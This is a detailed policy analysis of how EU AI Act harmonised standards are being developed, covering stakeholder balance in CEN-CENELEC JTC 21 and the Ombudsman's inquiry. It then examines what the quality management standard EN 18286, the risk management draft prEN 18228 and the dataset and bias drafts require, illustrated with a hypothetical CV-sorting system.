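According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded to the survey, and the results may not be representative. If just over half of the respondents came from outside industry, and the 49 who did not respond all worked for companies, the true share from outside industry would be about 38 percent. It could also be well above half. The Commission also did not explain who counts as an "independent", and a self-employed consultant's main client might be a technology company.

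A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting, including three days in Delft in January and five in London in March, while a charity with one person working on AI has to choose which meetings to attend. People outside industry often do the work unpaid, and those who have time to propose wording usually have more effect than those who only object to it.

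EU law tries to correct for this by funding four organisations to represent weaker interests in standard-setting. All four follow JTC 21, but their roles differ a lot:

- **Small Business Standards**, for small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- **ANEC**, for consumers, has experts in every working group.
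- **ETUC**, for workers, leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups.
- **ECOS**, for the environment, mostly monitors the work.

The European Commission puts average annual EU grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants have to cover all the organisations' standardisation work, of which AI is a small part. Other groups also take part, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

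The small firms' representative chairs the group responsible for some of the most important standards, so these firms have more access than the criticism suggests. But none of the four organisations is a member of CEN or CENELEC, so none can vote on a standard. They must instead persuade national bodies, and they told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented participation at national level reduces their influence. Long procedures and the cost of taking part also make it harder for them to affect the result.

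Outsiders cannot easily check which side is right about industry's influence. The standards bodies' online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. When participants use information from a meeting beyond what is in the official minutes, the bodies' code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who else attended or who those attendees work for.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

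In its July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. It also wanted rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The European Commission rejected the comparison because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to standards drafting would exclude any company that makes AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not rule out disclosure, because a company can take part in the drafting and have its participation made public.

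In a reply annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed to their internal rules, under which working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. They said that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a dedicated website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Readers can use the newsletter to follow which drafts are progressing, but not to find out who proposed a particular clause or why the group accepted it.

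By April 2026 the Ombudsman was satisfied with much of what the Commission had told her, but not with its answers on transparency. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure could also cover agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the legal instruments the Commission could use to require more openness.

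The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society participation. She also made suggestions for more transparency.

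The decision clears the Commission of neglecting its supervision, but it does not establish that JTC 21's membership is balanced. It also could not force CEN and CENELEC to change their rules, because the Ombudsman's powers cover EU institutions, not private associations.

The Commission has more leverage than she does. M/613 already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every three months, including on how they have made participation effective. If the Commission has to renew the request after February 2027, it could add a duty to publish each expert's employer. The standards bodies may refuse a request. Because they sell the finished texts, they would have a commercial reason to resist publishing drafts, but publishing a list of employers would not reduce their sales.

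## The quality management standard, EN 18286

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should build and run the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Like Article 17, it applies to the company rather than to each piece of software. It does not limit, for example, how many qualified applicants CV-sorting software may wrongly reject.

### Approval and citation

Sources give different dates for the standard's approval because they refer to different steps. The national standards bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) therefore places the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert dates the formal adoption of the text to 12 July. National versions followed, and the Estonian one has been valid since 3 August, according to Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026).

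The Commission cited the standard on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and only this last date matters for the presumption of conformity.

Some wording and clause numbers changed between the October 2025 draft and the published standard, so the draft is a better guide to the standard's structure and reasoning than to its exact text.

### What "quality" means here

CEN's draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils "regulatory requirements". A note points out that this differs from ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, in which quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, CV-sorting software that unlawfully discriminates against older applicants lacks quality, even if an employer is delighted that it halves the time spent on hiring.

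EN 18286 adapts its definition of quality from ISO 9000, which supplies the vocabulary for ISO 9001 and defines quality as a matter of degree. EN 18286 leaves out the reference to degree, so a system either fulfils the requirements or does not. This suits a pass-or-fail assessment, but it doesn't make "an appropriate level of accuracy" any easier to measure.

The provider must also list the AI systems that its quality management system covers. An auditor can start with this list, because a company with excellent procedures for its CV-sorting software could still have left its exam-scoring software off it.

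Companies whose AI is not high-risk may also use the standard, though they get less from it. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) estimate in *EN 18286*, a set of webinar slides from the British standards and certification company BSI, that an assessor could fully apply about 47 percent of the clauses to such a company. Another 37 percent would need reinterpreting. The remaining 16 percent, including most of the compliance strategy, would have no content because the legal duties behind them do not apply.

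### Compliance strategy and management responsibility

The provider first works out which legal requirements apply to its systems, then writes a compliance strategy. Under the draft, this strategy must cover the quality management system, the essential requirements, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

For each essential requirement, the provider chooses one or more ways to comply: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on an internal solution based on a detailed risk assessment. Most providers are now in a similar position, because the Commission has not yet cited a standard for any of the essential requirements. An auditor can easily check that the provider's compliance strategy has an entry for each requirement, but needs some knowledge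 of falls to judge whether the fall detector's internal solution is good enough.

Top management must adopt a quality policy, and the provider must assign responsibilities and set quality objectives, which the draft defines as measurable goals for consistently meeting the legal requirements. For example, a provider might aim to investigate every complaint of discrimination within ten working days. An auditor can check whether the provider meets this deadline, which the provider chose itself.

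The draft also separates two kinds of risk that companies easily confuse. The planning clause covers risks to the quality management system, such as the resignation of the only employee who knows how to report an incident. A later clause on product realisation (designing and building the AI system) covers risks that the system poses to other people.

### Design and verification

The standard covers a system's life from inception to retirement, with requirements for design, development, verification and validation. CEN's draft defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. For validation, those requirements must also be "adequate for an intended purpose".

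Suppose the CV-sorting company has specified that its software may wrongly reject at most 5 in 100 qualified applicants. An auditor checking the latest release would probably ask for:

- the written requirement, with its date
- the test plan and the origin of the test CVs
- the results, and the exact version of the software that produced them
- the name of the person who approved the release, and the date

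The auditor would record a nonconformity, which the draft defines as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, if the company released version 3.2 based on a test of version 3.1 when its own procedure required a new test. The auditor would also record one if the software wrongly rejected 7 in 100 and the company released it without following its procedure for failed tests. Two competent auditors should agree on both cases.

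Auditors might disagree about validation. If the company had set its limit at 20 in 100, one auditor could object based on the definition, though it contains no figure to cite, and another could accept the company's written reasons.

The draft is looser still about evidence on fundamental rights. According to a note, verification in this area "can include" consulting people the system may affect, testing under real-world conditions and review by independent experts. In standards, requirements use "shall", while "can" expresses only a possibility, so an auditor could not fail the company on this note alone for never speaking to a rejected applicant. An annex describes how to consult interested parties, but it is informative, so it contains no requirements either.

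### Data management and suppliers

Article 17 requires providers to have systems and procedures for all the data work they do before marketing an AI system, including collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data. An auditor could pick one CV from the training data and ask where it came from, who labelled the applicant "qualified" and on what instructions. If nobody can answer, either the procedure is missing or the staff did not follow it. The draft standards on data address whether the CVs as a whole are representative of real applicants.

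Many providers also use components made by others. The CV-sorting company might use another company's language model, which the developer could change suddenly. Article 25 of the Act generally requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access that the provider needs. The draft has a clause on the supply chain and another on changes to AI systems, and the auditor would need both in this example. The contract might require the supplier to announce updates, but that helps job applicants only if the CV-sorting company then retests its software.

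A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider therefore needs a procedure for deciding which changes qualify. An auditor can verify that someone made and recorded this decision for each update, though engineers may reasonably disagree about whether a particular update affects compliance.

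### Monitoring and incident reporting

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is difficult for CV-sorting software because an employer soon notices when the software recommends someone unsuitable, but rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. A company could therefore follow its plan and still miss mistaken rejections, the error that matters most to applicants, unless the plan requires recruiters to read a sample of the rejected CVs.

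Auditors can check incident reporting against firmer criteria. Under Article 73 of the Act, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify.

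Suppose an employer writes to the CV-sorting company on 3 March that the software has rejected every applicant over fifty. The auditor would ask for the reporting procedure, the complaints log and the company's assessment of the complaint. If the company judged it a serious incident, the auditor would also ask for the report to the authority and proof of when it was sent. Sending the report on 25 March would be a nonconformity. Leaving the complaint unread in a sales representative's inbox would also be a nonconformity if the procedure required staff to pass such messages on.

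A decision that the complaint was not a serious incident is harder to audit. The software may have rejected those applicants for lawful reasons, and determining whether it did requires a legal analysis. The auditor can verify that a qualified person did the analysis in time and recorded the reasons. The auditor can use the deadline as a clear criterion only after someone has decided that it applies.

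### Documentation

The provider needs records of all this work. The draft accepts documented information in any format, so the provider may use its software development tools instead of producing paper files for the auditor. The draft's definition of a procedure also includes unwritten procedures, but this is of limited use to providers because Article 17 requires the quality management system to be documented in "written policies, procedures and instructions".

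Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep their quality management system documentation and each AI system's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. An auditor can check the retention period by comparing dates, but for a young company can verify only that it has a retention rule and has deleted nothing so far.

### What Table ZA.1 covers

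The central entry in Table ZA.1, in Annex ZA of EN 18286, is Article 17(1) of the AI Act, which lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, from the compliance strategy to the allocation of responsibilities. A provider that follows the standard's matching clauses can claim the presumption of conformity for those elements, assuming that the presumption extends to Article 17.

The table attaches conditions to two subjects. The clauses on risk management count only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The entry therefore helps the provider much less than it appears to, because the provider must first establish that it meets Article 9. EN 18286 does not explain how to do that. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is meant to. Until the Commission cites a standard on Article 9, the CV-sorting company will have to persuade the authority by other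 means that the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable.

For technical documentation, the condition is that the file contains every item in Annex IV of the Act. An assessor can check this much more easily, by going through the list to see what is missing. The list includes a description of the system's development, signed test reports and the plan for monitoring after sale. However, it also includes a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system, and a file with two weak sentences on this might be complete but unconvincing.

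Table ZA.1 marks paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 17 as "Not covered". They mostly determine how the duty applies to different kinds of provider:

- **Article 17(2)** makes the implementation proportionate to the size of the provider, as long as the provider keeps the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.
- **Article 17(3)** allows providers that already need a quality management system under another EU product law to include the AI elements in it.
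- **Article 17(4)** treats financial institutions as complying with most of Article 17 if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. They still need the elements on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

A start-up with five employees might merge several procedures into one and cite its size as the reason. The draft's introduction allows such adjustments, but the presumption of conformity does not cover proportionality. If an authority thinks the start-up has cut too much, the start-up has to argue directly from Article 17(2). A medical device maker that combines EN 18286 with its existing quality management system has a similar problem. CEN's draft describes that combination as desirable, but following EN 18286 creates no presumption that the combined system satisfies Article 17(3).

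The table also includes a remark that applying the standard does not by itself ensure compliance with the Act. The CV-sorting company could follow every clause and still sell software that is too inaccurate to comply with Article 15. It also still has to complete a conformity assessment before selling the software.

Some of the marketing around the standard overstates what it does. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, wrote that the draft turns all thirteen elements into "concrete, auditable requirements" and that complying with its clauses would reverse the burden of proof once the Commission cited it. The first claim is true of deadlines and records, but not of whether an error limit is adequate. The second leaves out the condition on Article 9. Naderi and colleagues present certification to EN 18286 as a possible route to presumed conformity, but under Article 40 the presumption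 comes from following the standard, and a certificate is only evidence that a company does so.

### How it differs from ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies already follow ISO 9001 or the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and would prefer not to build another system. The three standards compare as follows:

| | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The organisation and its products and services | The organisation's development and use of AI | A defined set of AI systems that must comply with the AI Act |
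| Main aim | Satisfying customers and meeting the requirements on its products | Responsible AI, in line with the organisation's objectives | Meeting legal requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Risks considered | Anything that could affect the intended results | The same, plus an assessment of effects on individuals and society | Harm to people, property or the environment, with separate treatment of risks to the management system |
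| Compliance strategy for the AI Act | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring of each system after sale under Article 72 | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents to authorities | No | No | Yes |

The last three rows largely follow the comparison by Naderi and colleagues. BSI sells certification to these standards, which gives it a reason to emphasise the gaps. The slides also wrongly state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. The maker of CV-sorting software, for example, does its own. But the slides are right about the gaps, because neither international standard was written for the AI Act, and a company could satisfy both without a procedure for the 15-day deadline.

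ISO/IEC 42001 and CEN's draft define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which the organisation relates to its own objectives. In CEN's draft, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and does not include an organisation's lost revenue. For fundamental rights, severity depends partly on how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can undo it and whether the victims are under 18.

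ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals, groups and society, but it leaves them considerable freedom in how they respond. Many of its specific measures, including those on data, are controls in an annex, and an organisation may leave one out if it justifies the omission. Article 17 requires every provider to have data management procedures, although a provider may scale them to its size.

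The Commission had already ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 could in theory have adopted it with a supplement, but the supplement would have had to replace the definitions, make optional controls compulsory and add the duties towards authorities. A separate standard is probably easier to read and audit than one with so many amendments.

JTC 21 took many definitions from the template that ISO uses for all its management standards, and changed them where the law required it. For instance, it removed expectations that are only "generally implied" from the definition of a requirement. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high for leadership, planning, support and internal review, and weakest for controls on individual products. Because the draft's annexes map its clauses to both ISO standards, the law firm CMS concluded in *The first draft AI Act standard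 for public consultation* that most organisations could adapt their existing systems. That seems right for a company with working procedures for its products. A company whose ISO/IEC 42001 system consists mainly of policies and committee meetings has more to build, because it lacks the records for each AI system that Article 17 depends on.

### Whether good procedures make good systems

In its announcement of the approval, CEN-CENELEC wrote that the standard translates the law into "practical processes which can be verified" and gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. An auditor can verify the processes, but that does not guarantee the benefit to consumers, because a company can carefully document, test and approve a bad product.

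A manufacturer can also deceive the auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality management system. The company hid the silicone from the auditors and kept records that described a different product from the one surgeons were implanting.

Defenders of quality management can reply that test results are worth little without it. Suppose the CV-sorting company reports that its software wrongly rejects only 4 in 100 qualified applicants. That figure is meaningless if the engineers trained the software on the same CVs they used for the test, ran the test thirty times and reported the best result, or changed the software afterwards. An outsider who sees only the figure cannot detect any of this, but an auditor who examines the test plan, version history and full set of results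 has a reasonable chance of doing so. Procedures also matter after the test, because the system's performance may deteriorate within months and nobody would notice without monitoring.

This reply shows that an assessor needs evidence about procedures, but not that such evidence is enough. An audit can also discredit a test result more easily than it can confirm one. A single undocumented change to the software makes the figure of 4 in 100 unreliable, but even flawless records don't show whether the test CVs resembled those of real applicants.

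The value of the procedures also depends on the requirements the company applies through them. At present the company sets most of these itself, because the standards on accuracy, data and risk are unfinished. An audit under EN 18286 could establish that the company tested the version it sold, found 4 wrongful rejections in 100 and would have stopped the release at 6. But EN 18286 gives an applicant no basis for judging whether 4 is too many.

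## The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to reduce the risks of its system until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft standard for that article, sets out a process for identifying, estimating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The version that went out for public enquiry in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". For example, it does not limit how many qualified applicants CV-sorting software may wrongly reject.

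### A process from medical devices

JTC 21 evidently modelled the draft on ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The clauses come in nearly the same order, from management responsibilities and staff competence to the collection of information after sale. The draft also takes its definition of the risk management file, the set of records the process produces, from ISO 14971. The sentence on acceptable risk levels is almost identical, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers".

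To suit AI, the draft adds a clause on testing, which Article 9 requires, and extends the definition of harm to cover fundamental rights. ISO 14971 has a clause under which a manufacturer may accept a risk that exceeds its criteria if the medical benefits outweigh it. The draft has no separate clause for this, which makes sense for a product like CV-sorting software. The employer saves time while applicants risk being wrongly rejected, whereas a patient with a new heart valve gets the benefit as well as the risk.

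The draft draws much less on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, which it covers in a one-page annex without requirements. ISO 31000 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 23894, offers similar guidance to organisations that develop or use AI. Under ISO 31000, a company may respond to a risk by buying insurance against lawsuits. prEN 18228 excludes risks to organisations from its scope, so insurance would not count as reducing the risk to applicants.

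### From intended purpose to residual risk

The provider first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, under a policy for which the draft makes management responsible. It then describes the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which may be deliberate or accidental. For example, if the provider designed its software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and tells recruiters to read every CV, it can foresee that some employers will use the software to hire managers, and that busy recruiters will read only the top twenty CVs.

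Next, the provider looks for hazards, which the draft defines as potential sources of harm, and works out how each could harm someone. One hazard might be training data drawn almost entirely from people who never took a career break. If a woman returning to work after four years applies, the software may rank her near the bottom. She is then in a "hazardous situation", meaning she is exposed to the hazard. She is harmed if no recruiter reads her CV and she misses the chance of an interview.

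As in the draft of EN 18286, the provider estimates each risk from the probability and severity of the harm. The probability depends partly on whether people can avoid or limit the harm. If the software ranks 1 in 100 qualified applicants too low, and recruiters who check the rejected CVs catch half of these mistakes, 1 in 200 qualified applicants is wrongly rejected. According to a note, severity does not have to be a number, so the provider may rate a lost interview as "moderate" or "serious". The same rejection is more severe for someone who has been unemployed for a year than for someone with three other offers.

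The provider then evaluates the risk against the criteria. Under Article 9, it must first reduce risks through design, then add protective measures for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The draft contains a similar hierarchy of controls. The company could retrain the software to stop penalising career breaks, have recruiters read the CVs just below the cut-off, or put a warning in the instructions. The warning is cheapest but works only if recruiters read it and act on it. An assessor could reasonably object if the company chose the warning when its engineers could have fixed the ranking.

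After verifying the controls, the provider evaluates the residual risk (the risk that remains), first for each risk and then for the whole system. The second evaluation matters because small risks add up. For example, ten separate flaws might each cause the system to wrongly reject 1 in 500 qualified applicants, well within a limit of 1 in 100. If the flaws affect different applicants, together they cause the system to wrongly reject 1 in 50.

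The provider reviews the whole process and keeps collecting information after the sale. If employers start using the software for jobs the provider never considered, the provider must revisit the risk analysis. An assessor can trace most of this work through the risk management file, and can fail a provider that never tested a control or skipped the evaluation of overall risk.

### The same software passes and fails

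Suppose two companies license identical CV-sorting software and each sells it under its own name, which makes both of them providers. Tests show that it wrongly rejects 1 qualified applicant in 200. The companies have set different limits:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable rate of wrongful rejection | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrongful rejections allowed per 10,000 qualified applicants | 100 | 10 |
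| Wrongful rejections expected per 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both companies followed the process. A may continue towards the market, while B has to improve the software, abandon it or change its limit. The draft provides for updating the criteria, so B could adopt A's limit if it had grounds to. If B relaxed its limit the week after the failed test, an assessor should ask what new evidence justified the change. But B would not have faced that question if it had chosen 1 in 100 at the start. A company that sets a strict limit gains nothing under the draft and may have to delay its product.

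Assessors can audit against each limit, provided the company also defines "qualified applicant" and specifies the test method. But the draft gives them no comparable basis for agreeing on which company chose the right limit.

The Act does not settle what risk is acceptable either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that it leaves part of the assessment of concrete risks to providers and deployers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the Act nor the standards would answer the hard legal and political questions in the essential requirements, and the draft does not answer the question of acceptable risk.

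### How an assessor could challenge provider A

The assessor could start with the word "objective". The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and has a short annex on such evidence for acceptability criteria. If A's limit rests only on a manager's opinion, the assessor has a good argument that the limit isn't objective. But A might produce a study in which experienced recruiters wrongly rejected 3 qualified applicants in 100. The study would be objective evidence about recruiters and would make A's limit of 1 in 100 look reasonable, but it would not establish that applicants should have to accept that limit.

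A has also broken its own policy if that policy requires the software to perform at least as well as the best product on the market and a competitor's product wrongly rejects only 1 in 400. Even without the policy, the competitor's result would matter, because under the draft providers are expected to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account.

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page with a long extract from the draft, gives its definition of acceptable risk as a level accepted in context "based on the current values of society". This means that A cannot simply decide that a risk is acceptable because it suits the business. However, the definition gives the assessor no way to establish what society would accept. An opinion poll might help, but most people have probably never considered how often hiring software should make mistakes.

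Better questions do not solve the problem either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a questionnaire for checking recruitment systems against the Act, with questions about how providers define acceptable residual risk and what the system's overall residual risk is. A could answer both precisely, and the assessor would still have to decide whether the answers were good enough.

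The Act gives the assessor a stronger argument than the draft does. Article 9 requires providers both to reach an acceptable residual risk and to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If A's engineers could reach 1 in 400 with two weeks' work, A arguably has to do it, even though 1 in 200 already meets its limit.

This dispute has already arisen over medical devices. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 included annexes warning that the standard seemed to let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable, while EU law required them to reduce all risks as far as possible. Annex ZA of prEN 18228 could include a similar warning. Without one, A could follow the standard and claim the presumption of conformity with Article 9, and the authority would have to prove that the law required more.

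A duty to reduce every risk as far as possible is hard to satisfy, because engineers can nearly always reduce a risk a little further. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that such a duty in the Commission's original proposal was unworkable and proposed a test of reasonableness, drawing partly on medical device law. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly links acceptable residual risk to the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, companies need not make a small improvement if its cost would be grossly disproportionate.

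This would help the assessor, who could ask A how much work the next improvement would take and how much it would likely help. If A could halve the number of wrongful rejections in two weeks, it would be hard to justify not doing so. If it would take two years, assessors might well disagree about whether A should do it, but that question is more specific than whether 1 in 100 is "acceptable".

### Whether a provider can score discrimination

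The draft's definition of harm includes any "interference" with fundamental rights, even one that causes no loss. If hiring software unlawfully rejects an applicant because of her age, she has suffered harm even if she never finds out and gets a better job the next week. The provider has to estimate the probability and severity of that harm, as a manufacturer would for a faulty heart valve.

Critics object to accepting residual risk to rights. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) called this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with rights protection may do neither sufficiently. In *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, had urged the Commission to start from the rights at stake.

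The objection is convincing for direct discrimination. Suppose an employer can switch on a filter that rejects everyone over sixty, and the filter affects 1 qualified applicant in 10,000. A's limit of 1 in 100 would allow that filter. A court would ask whether the law permitted the employer to reject people because of their age, and the rarity of the rejections would not be a defence.

An average can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 500 of 10,000 qualified applicants are over 55, and the software wrongly rejects 50 people, 20 of them over 55. The error rate is then 1 in 25 for applicants over 55 and about 1 in 317 for everyone else. The overall rate is still 1 in 200, so A's software passes. To catch the difference, A would need a separate criterion for each group, and a lawyer would still have to consider whether the employer could justify the disparity.

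Providers cannot avoid estimating probabilities altogether. No company can prove that its software will never discriminate, so a rule that allowed no risk of discrimination would ban every hiring tool. A provider may have to accept a small chance that its software contains an undiscovered flaw, but it should not be able to use an acceptability criterion to justify knowingly selling software that treats a small number of people unlawfully.

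The drafters stated that they worked from established principles of product safety. They had little choice about the basic concept because, as Gornet and Maxwell note, the Act defines risk in the same way. To address the problem of rights, they add legal distinctions to the product safety process. For example, the draft separates absolute rights, which can never be limited, from qualified rights, which can be lawfully limited under certain conditions.

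According to the contents list in the German edition, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an annex on fundamental rights also covers who has a legal duty to respect them and how to assess the extent of an interference. The annex is informative, so a provider may ignore it, but could use it to consider whether the age filter is lawful before estimating how many people the filter affects.

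Some human rights organisations also use probability and severity. In December 2025 ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out. According to ETUC, the guide calls for structured discussion of the severity and likelihood of negative impacts. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method for assessing AI considers the scope, scale, probability and reversibility of effects on human rights. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts for its report *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), which includes guidance. ETUC's newsletter presents the report as evidence that a rights-based approach is feasible.

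This weakens the claim that nobody can usefully estimate a risk to rights, but it doesn't settle who should make the estimate or whether a low score can excuse an unlawful result. Assessors will also need new skills. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that including fundamental rights poses new challenges for conformity assessment bodies. For example, an engineer who can recalculate an error rate may not know when age discrimination is lawful.

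### Consulting the people affected

The choice between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 determines how many people lose an interview so that employers can save time. In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, Smuha and colleagues (2021) criticised the Commission's proposal for leaving providers too much discretion over such politically charged matters. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that these judgements involve values and conclude that making them requires guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

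The draft defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision. According to a note, consultation helps providers consider different views when they define acceptability criteria and evaluate risks. Providers can also consult "proxies", which are representatives such as charities, advocacy groups, independent experts and ombudspersons. Proxies are practical for CV-sorting software because the company rarely knows who its future applicants will be. It could instead invite an organisation for older workers to comment on its limit for acceptable risk.

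The note does not oblige A to consult anyone. If A does, an assessor can check whom it asked, when, and what it did with the answers. A meeting held after A had fixed the limit would not satisfy the definition. But if the older workers' organisation asked for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and A recorded its reasons for keeping 1 in 100, A would still have consulted it. A still decides the limit, but consultation gives applicants a chance to influence it and gives the assessor a record of objections that A would not otherwise have had to answer.

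The draft also treats what people report about their rights as relevant but not decisive. A note on interference explains that covert surveillance can interfere with someone's privacy even if they don't know about it. By the same reasoning, the CV-sorting company cannot treat a lack of complaints as proof that its software respects applicants' rights.

### The narrower scope and the 2026 enquiry

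JTC 21 narrowed the scope shortly before the enquiry. In February 2026, ETUC described a draft that covered effects on individuals, organisations, markets and society, and set out methods for determining whether a provider's measures could achieve an acceptable level of risk. The May scope covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the sentence leaving acceptable levels to providers replaces those methods.

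The narrower scope fits Article 9 better, since the Act does not require the CV-sorting company to manage risks to its own profits. The change also removed a mention of vulnerable people from the scope, but the definitions still cover them. The draft treats people as potentially vulnerable if they depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, and it mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability. Many applicants whom A's software ranks would qualify as potentially vulnerable.

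An earlier version drew many comments, including from trade unions, in a committee ballot in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The public enquiry ran until the end of July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *European standards supporting the AI Act*), though national deadlines varied. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a separate period for the bilingual German and English edition, from 11 September to 11 November.

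JTC 21 treats its ongoing projects as confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether any national body asked for fixed limits or for compulsory consultation. The result of the vote is not yet public either. In November, DIN's project page for *AI Risk Management* still listed only drafts.

iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date, a month after the Commission's standardisation request expires. If the draft passed the enquiry and CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, any objection to provider-set limits will have come too late for the first edition, even if the committee agrees with it.

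## The draft standards on datasets and bias

CV-sorting software learns from the CVs its developers give it. If past recruiters marked down people who had taken a career break, the software will probably do the same to new applicants who have taken one. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore regulates the data behind high-risk systems, and JTC 21 is writing two standards for it. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the first, prEN 18284, as "Quality and governance of datasets in AI". The second, prEN 18283, is titled "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems", and DIN lists a draft dated November 2026.

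Davenport (2025), who leads the working group writing both drafts, outlined their clauses as they stood in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The clauses may have changed since, but his slides give a reasonable idea of what each standard covers.

### What Article 10 demands of the data

Article 10 covers training data (which a model learns from), validation data (which developers use to tune it) and testing data (which they use to check the result). If a system involves no training, such as one that scores CVs by handwritten rules, the requirements apply only to the testing data.

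Under Article 10(3), all these data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", a qualification that does not apply to relevance. The CV-sorting company could excuse a few mistyped dates by showing that it had checked carefully, but it could not excuse irrelevant CVs by saying it had no others. It may combine datasets to meet the requirements, so a set of CVs from young applicants and another from older ones might meet them together even if neither would on its own.

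prEN 18284 is supposed to define metrics and methods for relevance, representativeness, correctness and completeness. The table gives examples of what these could look like for CV-sorting software. They are illustrations, not the draft's own measures.

| Article 10(3) | Possible measure | Record | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Share of CVs from the kinds of job the software will handle | Number of CVs per job type | Whether CVs for office jobs are any use for warehouse jobs |
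| Sufficiently representative | Each age group's share of the CVs, compared with its share of applicants | Both sets of figures and their sources | How large a gap is tolerable |
| Free of errors | Share of labels that a second recruiter rejects in a random sample | The sample and both recruiters' labels | Who is right when they disagree |
| Complete | Share of CVs that lack each type of information | Count of gaps per field | Which gaps matter |

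Matching the proportions of real applicants can still leave too little data on small groups. Suppose 2 percent of applicants mention a disability. If the company tests its software on 500 qualified people in the same proportions, only 10 of them will mention one. If the software wrongly rejects three of those 10, it may be treating disabled people badly. But even if its error rate were 10 percent for everyone, it would wrongly reject three or more of the 10 about 7 percent of the time by chance.

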